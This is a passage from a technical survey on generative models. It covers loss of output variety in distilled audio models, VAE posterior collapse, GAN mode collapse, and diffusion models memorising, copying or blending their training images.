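Two further losses had smaller effects. One penalises bad pronunciation by comparing the student's speech with real speech inside a network that recognises phonemes. The other penalises waves to which the teacher would assign high probability whatever the text. In paired comparisons with the snippet-joining system, listeners preferred the student trained with KL and power loss in 60% of cases and the older system in 15%, with no preference in the rest. Adding the phoneme loss changed this to 66% and 10%. Adding the other loss left preferences about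 the same but made the speech less noisy. The researchers did not test a student trained with KL alone, because it could achieve a low KL loss by producing very quiet audio.

The full student generated more than 500,000 amplitudes per second, over 20 times faster than playback. Listeners gave the student and the teacher the same score, 4.41. The snippet-joining system scored 4.19. Google put the student into its voice assistant. Listeners judged individual clips, so the scores do not measure whether the student reads a sentence in as many ways as the teacher does. Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019), in *Probability Density Distillation with Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Quality Parallel Waveform Generation*, confirmed that this kind of distillation gives worse speech without additional losses, and used an adversarial loss instead.

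### Posterior collapse

An autoregressive model can also predict too well for the system it is part of. In a *variational autoencoder*, an encoder network compresses each example into a short code z, and a decoder network reconstructs the example from the code. Designers hope that the code will capture overall properties, such as the topic or style of a sentence, so that they can control the output by changing the code.

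Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built such a system for text, with a decoder that generates one word at a time. Training maximises

E[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for sentence x, and p(z) is a fixed bell curve, the same for every sentence. This KL divergence, and so the penalty, grows as the code reveals more about the sentence.

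In nearly all the first training runs, the KL term fell to zero. The encoder produced the same distribution of codes for every sentence, and the decoder ignored the code and worked as an ordinary language model. This is called *posterior collapse*, after the technical name for q(z | x). *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) explains that the code is redundant when the decoder is strong enough to predict each word from the earlier words.

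Training makes the problem worse. Early on, the code is mostly noise, so the decoder improves faster by ignoring it. The encoder then receives almost no signal about how to make the code useful. The result resembles the network in the first section that learned to ignore its random input, except that the output here still varies because the decoder draws each word at random. That variation can no longer be controlled through the code.

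Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. They started the weight of the KL term at zero and gradually raised it to one, so that the encoder could learn a useful code before the full penalty applied. They also replaced some of the earlier words in the decoder's input with a placeholder, which made the code more useful to the decoder. On a standard collection of news text, a plain language model had a negative log-likelihood of 100 (lower is better). The repaired autoencoder used the code, which reduced the reconstruction error to 99, but the KL term added 2, for a total of 101.

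The code became really useful only when the decoder was made much weaker by receiving no earlier words. The total error was then 125, including 15 for the code, compared with 135 for a language model that also received no earlier words.

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, kept the strong decoder and changed the code. Their VQ-VAE replaces each encoder output with the nearest vector in a table of, for example, 512 vectors, so the code is a list of table entries. If training treats all entries as equally likely, each one always adds ln 512 nats, or 9 bits, to the KL term. The encoder can't reduce this by making the code uninformative, so the KL term no longer favours collapse.

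The researchers tested this on images from a 3D game environment with a strong autoregressive decoder, a combination that usually causes collapse. They encoded each image as three table entries, 27 bits in all. From these, the decoder reproduced the layout of the room and filled in the textures itself. In a speech version, the code preserved the words, but the decoder generated much of the delivery anew, so the reconstructions had a different melody and rhythm from the originals. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) later kept both the strong decoder and the original objective, and prevented collapse by restricting the distributions the encoder can choose from.

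### Distillation in current audio systems

Many recent audio systems generate a whole clip from noise in 50 to 100 steps, and developers again train fast students to imitate slow teachers. A common method, *distribution matching distillation*, uses the same reverse KL as Parallel WaveNet. Tian, Ke and colleagues (2026) used it in *AudioX-Turbo* to train a student that produces sound effects and music in four steps.

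Unlike the WaveNet student, this student cannot compute its own entropy, so a third network learns to model the student's outputs. Training adds noise to an output, uses the teacher and the third network to predict how to remove it, and adjusts the student according to the difference between their predictions. The teacher's prediction pulls outputs towards probable sounds, as the cross-entropy did, and the third network's prediction pushes them apart, as the entropy did.

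The weakness of reverse KL also carries over. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), a paper on video, points out that a student that has dropped a mode gets no signal to recover it. *VocalNet-MDM* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for generating speech in a few steps, because the student could concentrate on the most likely options. That can improve individual outputs while making them more alike.

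Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DMOSpeech 2*, measured the loss of variety in speech. They generated 50 readings for each of 20 combinations of text and voice, and calculated how much the pitch varied between readings. The 32-step teacher scored 0.666 and the four-step student 0.464, a drop of 30%. Yet the student made fewer word errors, and listeners found its English slightly more natural.

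Sound quality varied about as much as before, so the loss was mainly in melody and rhythm. Li and colleagues attribute this to the early steps, which set the intonation and timing, while later steps refine the sound. When the teacher did the first 14 steps and the student only the last two, pitch variation rose to 0.593. This combination took about three times as long as the student alone but was 1.8 times faster than the teacher.

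*Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training* (Novack, Evans and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of speeding up the same base model for sound effects. Presto combines reverse KL with an adversarial loss. The paper's own method, ARC, uses no teacher and trains the model to make clips that the discriminator scores as more real than actual recordings with the same description. A further loss trains the discriminator to check that sound and text match. Fourteen listeners rated the results from 1 to 5, and the paper also measured the average distance between embeddings of clips made from the same prompt.

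| Model | Steps | Variety (listeners) | Variety (automatic) | Quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 3.1 | 0.34 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Presto | 8 | 2.7 | 0.26 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| ARC | 8 | 4.4 | 0.41 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

Presto's margin of error for variety overlaps with the base model's, but the automatic measure also indicates less variety. Reverse KL may not be the only cause, because Presto's teacher uses guidance, which itself reduces variety. High variety is not always good. When ARC was trained without the loss that links sound to text, its automatic variety score rose to 0.57, but mainly because the clips no longer followed the prompt.

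In a more controlled test on image generation, *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) compares four-step students that had the same teacher and design but different losses. Distribution matching and adversarial losses reduced the range of images. A consistency-style loss, which trains the student to reach the same endpoint from neighbouring points on the teacher's path, preserved it. The adversarial result is the opposite of ARC's, so the effect on variety seems to depend on the adversarial method.

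Some systems still use squared error for part of this training. In *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a student first trains with squared error to jump straight to the end of the teacher's path. Its outputs drift towards the conditional mean and lose fine detail, so the researchers use this stage only as a warm-up. Adversarial training on real recordings then restores the detail.

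Other results do not show how varied the outputs are. AudioX-Turbo had an Inception Score of 12.37 on a standard set of sound descriptions, against 12.46 for its teacher. The score is higher when a classifier can clearly recognise each clip and the clips together cover many categories. A model that returned the same bark for every request for a dog could still do well, and the main evaluation includes no measure that compares several clips made from one prompt.

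## Adversarial networks that produce only some kinds of output

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, relies on adversarial training alone, whereas speech and audio systems usually use it to supplement another method. GANs, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, soon became known for unstable training and for losing variety in their output.

A GAN consists of two networks. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers z into an output G(z), such as an image. The *discriminator* receives either a real example or a generated one and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the example is real. The two networks train on the same quantity:

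E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples x and the second is over the random numbers. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it.

For any given generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of the data and q that of the generator. If developers could recompute this discriminator after every small change to the generator, the generator's loss would be lowest when its distribution matched the data exactly. In practice, the two networks take turns training, each against a temporarily fixed version of the other.

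### Why a fixed discriminator leads to a single output

Only the second average depends on the generator, and it is lowest when every output has the highest possible D. It doesn't compare outputs with one another, so the best generator turns every z into the same output, the one the discriminator scores highest. Several researchers had stated this result before Barnett (2018) wrote out a proof in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*.

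In the example with two clusters at −1 and +1, suppose the generator puts 75% of its outputs near +1 and 25% near −1. The ideal discriminator gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.40 near +1 and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 near −1. If these scores stay fixed, the generator does best by moving all its outputs to −1. The new ideal discriminator gives 0.33 near −1 and almost 1 near +1, so the generator does best by moving everything to +1, and the cycle repeats. Real updates are small, so each makes only part of this move, and the cycle may or may not die out.

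A generator that matches the data perfectly can still suffer mode collapse. The ideal discriminator then gives 0.5 everywhere, and Barnett points out that a generator with a single output would score just as well against it. Training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step should help in theory, but a discriminator that confidently rejects every generated example gives the generator almost no signal about how to improve.

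### The ring and the stacked digits

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) changed how the generator is trained. Its method, *unrolling*, computes how the discriminator would change over its next few training steps and uses that future discriminator to update the generator. If the generator concentrates on one point, the future discriminator gives that point a lower score, so the update also pushes the generator to spread out its output. Each extra step of unrolling makes training slower.

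The first test of unrolling used points in a plane that form eight bell-shaped clusters around a ring. The standard GAN moved from cluster to cluster without settling, and never put much probability on more than one at a time. With ten steps of unrolling, the generator soon spread out and converged to all eight.

For a larger test, Metz and colleagues put three random handwritten digits into the red, green and blue channels of one image, which gives 1,000 equally likely combinations. A classifier then read the digits in 25,600 images from each trained model. A perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times and almost certainly miss none. The table gives the average number of combinations that appeared at least once.

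| Discriminator size, relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

The gain from unrolling is clear for the smaller discriminator. For the larger one, the improvement from 628 to 817 is weak evidence because the results without unrolling varied so much between runs (the standard error was 141).

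Counting a combination after it appears only once also overstates the generator's variety. A generator that divides its outputs evenly among n of the 1,000 combinations has a reverse KL divergence of ln(1000/n). With the smaller discriminator, the measured divergence was 5.99 before unrolling and 4.66 after, which correspond to even splits among two or three combinations and about nine. With the larger discriminator, the same calculation gives about 76 combinations before unrolling and 239 after.

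The counts depend heavily on the networks. Metz and colleagues chose small networks because larger ones covered all 1,000 combinations even without unrolling. *PacGAN* (2017), which used a different set-up, reports only 48.7 combinations for the unrolled GAN. Its own method gives the discriminator several examples at once, which lets it detect a lack of variety among them. This method covered all 1,000 combinations in every trial and added only 0.3% to the discriminator's parameters.

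*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) compared two losses on the same small networks. With the conventional loss, the generator covered 693 of the 1,000 combinations. With a loss that scores each generated example relative to a real one, it covered all of them. Huang and colleagues explain that under the conventional loss a single boundary can separate all real examples from all generated ones, so the generator only has to move its outputs just past it. Comparing pairs in effect creates a boundary near every real example. Both losses needed a penalty that keeps the discriminator from reacting too sharply to small changes in its input, and training diverged when the penalty covered only real examples and not generated ones.

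Metz and colleagues also trained GANs on small photographs, and the images looked equally good with and without unrolling. For each of 1,280 training photographs, they then searched for the random numbers that made each generator's output as close as possible to the photograph. Of the four versions they compared, the one with ten steps of unrolling came closest for 61% of the photographs, and the standard GAN came closest for fewer than 1%.

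### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a GAN can make. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50%, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

Suppose a generator can make exactly 10,000 faces, all equally often. Any two outputs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the same face. A batch of 118 outputs contains 118 × 117 / 2 = 6,903 pairs, so the expected number of matches is 0.69 and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.69), or about 50%. In general, if batches of s outputs often contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² distinct outputs. Here, that gives an estimate of 118², or about 13,900 faces, which is the right order of magnitude.

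Generated images are never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person checked them.

A standard GAN design called DCGAN, trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, produced a duplicate in at least half of its batches of about 400 faces. This suggests it could produce no more than 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. In batches of 640, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90%. A second GAN, trained on the same photographs along with a network that turns images back into random numbers, needed batches of 1,000 to reach a 50% chance, which suggests it could produce about a million distinct faces. The closest training photographs were clearly different from the duplicates, so the generators were not copying.

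Arora and Zhang also enlarged the discriminator while keeping everything else fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to its size, then levelled off. This agrees with an earlier theoretical result that a discriminator of limited size cannot distinguish a very varied distribution from one with far fewer outputs.

The test has several limits:

- It assumes that outputs are about equally likely. If one image made up 10% of the outputs and all the others were different, a batch of 20 would contain a duplicate 61% of the time, and the estimate of 400 images would be far too low. Arora and Zhang regard such an imbalance as a failure in its own right.
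- The result depends on the similarity program, which can miss duplicates, and on what a person counts as the same face.
- Blurred images are hard to compare. The test did not work for variational autoencoders, whose faces had indistinct eyes and hair.
- A large estimate does not prove that the model covers all the data. A generator that produced endless different values near +1 and none near −1 would pass.

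### Adding squared or absolute error

A *conditional GAN* also receives an input, such as a map that labels each part of a street scene, and produces a matching photograph. Many photographs fit one map. Training with the adversarial loss alone often goes badly, so developers usually add a squared or absolute error between the output and the real photograph. Lee, Ha and Kim (2019) showed in *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation* that adding this error further reduces the variety of the outputs.

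The adversarial loss is lowest when the outputs for one input vary as much as the correct answers do. Squared error, as the first section explained, is lowest when the outputs do not vary at all. If an input has several correct answers, no generator can minimise both losses. Absolute error also discourages variety.

Lee and colleagues instead generated several outputs for each input and measured the error of their average. On the two-cluster data, a perfect sampler's outputs average close to 0, so its error would be about 1.05 with 24 outputs, compared with 2.02 with one. That is almost as low as the 1.01 of a constant output. Another version first trains a second network to predict the mean and variance of the correct answers, then trains the generator to produce outputs with that mean and variance.

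The researchers tested that version on three tasks. They measured variety by the average perceptual distance between images made from the same input. To measure realism, they showed each image to 33 people for a second or less and asked them to mark it as real or fake. A score of 1 means that people could not tell the generated images from real ones.

| Task | Variety, usual loss | Variety, new loss | Realism, usual loss | Realism, new loss |
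|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label maps to street photographs | 0.004 | 0.388 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Enlarging small face images | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Filling in missing parts of faces | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

With the usual loss, the generators almost completely ignored their random input. The new loss helped less with faces, probably because the input already fixes most of the face. Some other versions of the new loss made the street photographs varied but less realistic.

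### Where adversarial training is used now

Adversarial training now serves mainly to speed up diffusion models, which generate by removing noise from a random start in many steps. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several methods that use it to cut image and video generation to one or a few steps. Researchers often combine adversarial training with a reverse-KL loss, partly to compensate for the modes that loss drops, although *Data-Forcing Distillation* notes that the adversarial part is unstable.

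Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, trained one-step versions of two large image generators with only an adversarial loss, and old problems of adversarial training returned. When the trainable part of the discriminator was a plain transformer, training collapsed until they limited how strongly the transformer could respond to its input. Image quality then improved quickly, oscillated and slowly got worse. They largely solved this by redrawing a set of otherwise fixed random weights in the discriminator every 5,000 steps.

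Their one-step version of SDXL scored 11.03 on FID, against 19.29 for the original model. FID measures the distance between sets of generated and real images, so lower is better. It rises with a general loss of variety, but it does not show whether one prompt keeps producing much the same picture.

*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* compared five fast models with their slower teachers, using 256 images per prompt from each model. With one image per prompt, the fast model scored higher in all 20 comparisons. When each model was scored on its best image in a batch, the teacher overtook the fast model in 16 of them as the batch grew. On three prompts that both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its adversarially trained Turbo version always got right, the teacher's images were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as Turbo's.

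### A diffusion model that loses variety without a discriminator

Diffusion models, which are trained without an adversary, can also lose variety. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, studied a diffusion model simple enough for equations to predict its output distribution when the data have many dimensions. Its network removes noise by multiplying the noisy input by a single number b and adding the output of a very small neural network.

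They trained the small network on a bell-shaped distribution with the same variances and correlations as images of handwritten sevens. With two hidden units, it learned the two main directions in which sevens vary, one after the other. But the generated distribution was much narrower than the real one, because the same b applies to every direction.

At the noise level used in training, the best multiplier for a direction with variance v is 2v / (1 + v). After long training, the multiplier b equals this formula's value at the average variance over all directions. Suppose one direction in ten has variance 1 and the others have variance 0. The average is 0.1, so b becomes 0.18, while the best multiplier for the wide direction is 1. If the hidden units did not compensate, generation would shrink the standard deviation in that direction to about 0.04 instead of 1. Images are similar, since a few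 directions account for most of their variation.

Cui and colleagues call the result mode collapse, although the generated distribution becomes too narrow rather than losing whole clusters. When they trained a second model on the output of the first, the second model's distribution was even narrower and had no meaningful structure. They suggest fixing b at a large enough value instead of training it. Their model shows how a poor fit between network and data can cause collapse, but practical image generators are far larger and more flexible, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in them.

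## Diffusion models that copy their training images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise by minimising squared error, so each step of generation predicts an average. The images still come out sharp because the model averages over a smaller set of possible images at each step. A perfectly trained model would narrow this set to a single training image and copy it. Large models do sometimes copy, but most of their outputs are new, and researchers have several explanations for why.

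### The best possible denoiser

At each training step, the program takes a training image y, picks a noise level s and adds random noise with standard deviation s to every pixel. The network receives the noisy image x and predicts the clean image, and training reduces the squared error of its predictions. Many models predict the noise instead, which is equivalent because subtracting the predicted noise from x gives a prediction of the clean image.

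The same noisy image could have come from many training images, so the best prediction is a conditional mean. Apart from a rescaling of the image, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give this formula for it:

D(x, s) = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ  with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2s²)

The sum runs over all training images yᵢ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Training images closer to x get higher weights, and the noise level determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

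Suppose there are only two training points, −1 and +1. Expanding the squares and cancelling what the two weights have in common leaves e^(−x/s²) for −1 and e^(x/s²) for +1, so

D(x, s) = (e^(x/s²) − e^(−x/s²)) / (e^(x/s²) + e^(−x/s²)) = tanh(x/s²)

For x = 0.5 and s = 2, the prediction is 0.12. With so much noise, either point could have produced 0.5, so the weights are 56% for +1 and 44% for −1. For s = 0.3, the prediction is almost exactly 1, because noise would have to move −1 by five standard deviations to reach 0.5.

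### One large step or many small ones

Generation starts from pure noise, for example x = 6 at noise level 10. At each step the program moves x towards the prediction by the same fraction as the noise level drops. If the noise level halves, x moves halfway to the prediction. In the last step the noise level falls to zero, so x moves all the way.

| Noise level s | Current value x | Prediction tanh(x/s²) |
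|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The six steps end at 1.00, a copy of a training point. Starting from −6 would give the other training point. A single step from noise level 10 to zero would return the first prediction, 0.06, and two steps, stopping at noise level 2 in between, would return 0.30. Both outputs lie between the training points. About 95% of starting values fall between −20 and 20, and a single step would take these to outputs between −0.2 and 0.2.

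For images, the equivalent of 0.06 is a blur of every picture the noise could have become. This is why single-step outputs fell inside the circle in Wang and colleagues' eight-cluster test, and why developers who want fast generation usually retrain the model with a different objective.

Many steps give sharp outputs even if the model does not copy. Suppose the points −1 and +1 are the centres of two clusters with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the first section. The best denoiser for that whole distribution, a special case of a formula that Buchanan and colleagues also give, is

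(0.01·x + s²·tanh(x / (s² + 0.01))) / (s² + 0.01)

This is almost the same as tanh(x/s²) at high noise levels but differs at low ones. For x = 0.93 and s = 0.02, the denoiser for the clusters returns 0.933, hardly changing the value, while the copying denoiser returns 1.00. Whether a model copies therefore depends on how it denoises at low noise levels.

### Copies extracted from image generators

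Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that large image generators can reproduce individual training images. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model trained on 160 million captioned images. To find likely copies, they compared embeddings of the training images, selected the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates and used their captions as prompts.

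The researchers generated 500 images for each caption, 175 million in all. They used larger denoising steps than usual, which made generation about ten times faster but slightly less faithful. A prompt normally gives a different picture for each random start, so the program flagged a probable copy if at least ten of the 500 images were nearly identical.

By a strict measure of pixel distance, 94 training images had near-identical copies among the outputs. Checking by eye raised the total to 109. More than half showed a recognisable person. Most of the copied images occurred at least 100 times in the training set, though 100 copies are only about one in a million of its images. The search targeted duplicated images, so it does not measure how often the model copies images that occur once.

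Nasr and colleagues found 23 copies in Imagen, a larger Google model, with only 1,000 prompts. This rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, though part of the difference may arise because the prompts came from the 1,000 most duplicated images. A second test avoided this problem by using the 500 training images least like any others. Imagen reproduced three of them, although each occurred only once in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 images chosen the same way. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller data set.

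The researchers also trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Among about a million outputs, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the set. A fixed distance threshold did not work because any two pictures of blue sky are close to each other, so they counted an output as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to that image's nearest neighbours.

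Removing duplicates from the training data does not fully prevent copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and found copies even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Some of the copies were *template verbatims*, in which most of a training image reappears but part of it changes. These are harder to detect because the part that changes has to be masked.

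Webster's attack needs far less computation because it uses images that the model generates in a single step. The formula for the best denoiser suggests why copies can appear so early. When the model receives a caption, the best denoiser averages only the training images with that caption. If the caption belongs to only one image, the average is that image at every noise level, so even one large step returns it without blur.

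*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on extra information, such as known captions, a searchable training set or several models trained on different parts of the data. A researcher without these could miss many copies. The counts also come from deliberate searches, so they do not show how often ordinary users receive a copy.

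### When copying starts

Small data sets make copying easy to produce. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) continued training a CIFAR-10 model for 50,000 steps on part of the data. Every sample shown was a near-copy when that part had 100 images, but none was when it had 20,000.

The length of training matters too. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) trained models on CIFAR-10 subsets for 40,000 passes through the data, ten times the usual number, and reported the highest share of copies at any point in training. This shows what a model can memorise, but exaggerates how much it would copy after normal training.

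Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, distinguished the time at which a model starts generating good images from the time at which it starts copying its training images. They trained networks with four million parameters on small grayscale photographs of faces, varying the number of photographs from 128 to 32,768. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

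Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the data set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Between these two points, the model produced good images and no copies. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its image quality reached its best level.

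Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found the same proportional growth on CIFAR-10 subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 images. They took memorisation to start when the error on the training images began to fall below the error on new images. Larger networks reached this point sooner, but they also produced better images before it.

Doubling the number of images processed in each step halved the number of steps before copying started. Together with the proportional growth, this suggests that copying begins once the network has processed every image a fixed number of times. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole data set in every step, so the network processed each image once per step. Copying still started later with larger sets, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Marion and Wu used only 16 to 128 images per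 step, and each result may hold for the range of images per step in which it was tested.

### Why large models mostly do not copy

One explanation is limited *capacity*. Suppose the two clusters contain 1,000 training numbers. A network can represent the true denoiser by storing two centres and a width, but to copy, it must store all 1,000 numbers. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves more generally that the network size needed to represent the copying denoiser grows with the number of training examples, while a compact network can represent the true one.

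The same paper proves that the copying denoiser has a lower training error than the true one, and that the difference can stay substantial even with large data sets. Training therefore pushes a large enough network toward copying. Removing some connections in a trained network reduced copying without lowering image quality.

Buchanan and colleagues used this to predict the size at which a network switches to copying. Their data came from a known mixture of bell curves, so they could compute the training error of the true denoiser and of a denoiser that stores as many training examples as its size allows. They expected networks to copy when the second error was lower, and trained networks switched close to the predicted size. The networks had the same mathematical form as the mixture, which makes the prediction much easier than for an ordinary image generator.

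A network can produce new images for a long time during training and then start to copy. Capacity alone does not explain this delay, because the networks that Bonnaire and colleagues trained were large enough to copy. The researchers instead proposed an explanation based on timing. At low noise levels, the copying denoiser for 1,000 numbers is a staircase that jumps from one training number to the next, while the true denoiser is nearly a straight line within each cluster. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and jagged ones much later, so training passes close to the true denoiser on the way to the copying one.

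The researchers confirmed this mathematically for a simple network whose first layer stays fixed at random values. The network has to learn two groups of components. The time needed to learn the first group does not depend on the size of the data set, but the time needed for the second, which contains the details of individual examples, grows in proportion to that size. If the data set is large enough, the network cannot represent these details and never copies, however long it trains.

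Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that large networks learn to produce new outputs before they memorise. They recommend stopping training after a time proportional to the size of the data set. Both studies are limited guides to large systems. Bonnaire and colleagues tested networks of only 1 to 16 million parameters, mostly with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam method that most developers use. With Adam and artificial data, the two times still appeared, but after far fewer steps.

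Noise in the training target may also help prevent copying. For each noisy image, the network's target is the single image that the program started from, not the average D. With two training points and s = 1, the target at x = 0 is −1 or +1 with equal probability and has a variance of 1. At x = 3 it is almost always +1, and the variance is only 0.01. Targets therefore vary most in the regions between training examples. Vastola (2025), in *Generalization Through Variance*, calculated what several simple models typically learn from such targets and found that they reproduce the training distribution with its gaps filled in. The effect is weaker around isolated examples, which is consistent with Imagen's copying of unusual images.

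The *architecture* of the network could limit copying too. Marion and Wu summarise research on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Because such a network processes small regions, it cannot easily tie each region to one complete training image, although it may still combine regions from several. Marion and Wu did not test this explanation, because it is difficult to change only the architecture.

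### Does early stopping settle the question?

In May 2026 Marion and Wu argued that large diffusion models do not copy mainly because training stops early and the time a model takes to start copying grows in proportion to the size of its data set. Training on a very large data set until the model copied would take too much computation. They suggest that researchers should now study what a model learns before copying starts.

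The proportional growth is well supported for small data sets, since several groups found it with different images and training settings. Applying it to large models is an extrapolation, which Marion and Wu call a conjecture. The largest data set in these experiments had 32,768 images, and Stable Diffusion's training set was almost 5,000 times larger.

Kaiser and Kollmann give a more serious reason for doubt in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think* (2026). They added noise to images and had leading pretrained image models reconstruct them in one step, as in training. At middle noise levels, the models reconstructed training images much better than new ones. The gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller data sets. Eventually, reconstructions of new images got worse while those of training images kept improving.

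So these models had already passed the point Marion and Wu use to mark the start of memorisation. Yet when Kaiser and Kollmann generated images from pure noise in the usual way, the gap stopped growing or even shrank as training continued. To find out why, they ran normal generation down to a middle noise level and then made the model finish in one step. The gap stayed small, so the cause had to be the noisy images the model received at that level.

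In training, the model's noisy input images lie in a round cloud around each training image. During generation, the model's own earlier steps produce its inputs, which mostly lie outside these clouds. The model has therefore memorised how to denoise inputs that it rarely receives during generation. Researchers do not yet know why generation rarely produces such inputs.

A small two-dimensional model shows why the memorisation peaks at middle noise levels. Kaiser and Kollmann represented the network's error by blurring every training point with a bell curve of width δ, which gives the same kind of formula as the denoiser for two clusters above. When the noise is much larger than δ, all predictions are close to the average of the data. When it is much smaller, the denoiser leaves its input almost unchanged. The denoiser can pull an input towards a particular training point only at noise levels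 in between, and only if δ is small compared with the distance between points.

The evidence about generation is limited because it relies on a distance between whole sets of images, similar to FID, and does not count copies. Marion and Wu found that such distances were nearly the same for training and new images even after their models had started to copy. The measure can detect memorisation, since it showed a growing gap for one-step reconstructions, but a small gap does not rule out individual copies.

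Other results also distinguish memorisation from copying. Nasr and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 model's errors to infer whether a given image had been in its training set. They identified more than 70% of the training images while misidentifying only 1% of the others, far more than the 2.5% of images they could extract. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copies consistently appear some time after training and test errors diverge.

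Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, explain how this can happen in theory. They analysed very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. The network first learns the overall spread of the data. It then reduces its training error to nearly zero by adding narrow corrections around the noisy training images, in areas that generation almost never reaches. It copies only in a third phase, after much longer training.

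The second phase is still harmful, because the network loses what it had learned about the overall spread and its outputs become more like pure noise. Early stopping is usually justified as a way to prevent a network from fitting random errors in its targets. That argument does not apply here either, because the remaining randomness is vanishingly small when the data have many dimensions. But these networks can produce only a single bell-shaped approximation of the data, so the theory shows that a model can overfit without copying but does not show how an image generator behaves.

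A general copying time is also a poor guide to when particular images will be copied. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with handwritten digits and measured how many other training images lay near each one. Images with few close neighbours were copied more often. With more training data, copying became rarer and depended less on the number of close neighbours. A developer who stops training well before the average image is at risk may still release a model that reproduces a few isolated or heavily duplicated images.

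## Diffusion models that blend their training images

The exact denoiser for a training set produces only copies of the training images, so a diffusion model makes new images only where its network differs from that denoiser. If the network smooths out the denoiser's sharp changes, each output blends several similar training images. If it computes each pixel from a small surrounding region, an output can combine parts of different training images.

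### Smoothing the exact denoiser

With training points at −1 and +1 and little noise, the exact denoiser's prediction jumps from −1 to +1 as the input crosses zero. In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) argue that a network learns a gentler slope instead, so several training examples contribute to predictions near zero.

Developers can also add smoothing deliberately. For example, Zhou and colleagues propose dividing the exponents in the denoiser's weights by a temperature. For x = 0.5 and noise level 0.3, the exact prediction is almost 1, but a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.50. If the temperature is too high, distant training images also get weight, and the output no longer looks like a real image.

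Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2025), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, smoothed the exact formula by hand and generated images without training a diffusion network. Apart from a rescaling, their denoiser is

D̃(x, s) = (1/M) · Σ D(x + σεₘ, s)

Here D is the exact denoiser, the εₘ are M random numbers (or lists of numbers, for images) that stay fixed during generation, and σ sets the amount of smoothing. The formula makes M slightly shifted copies of the input, applies D to each and averages the results.

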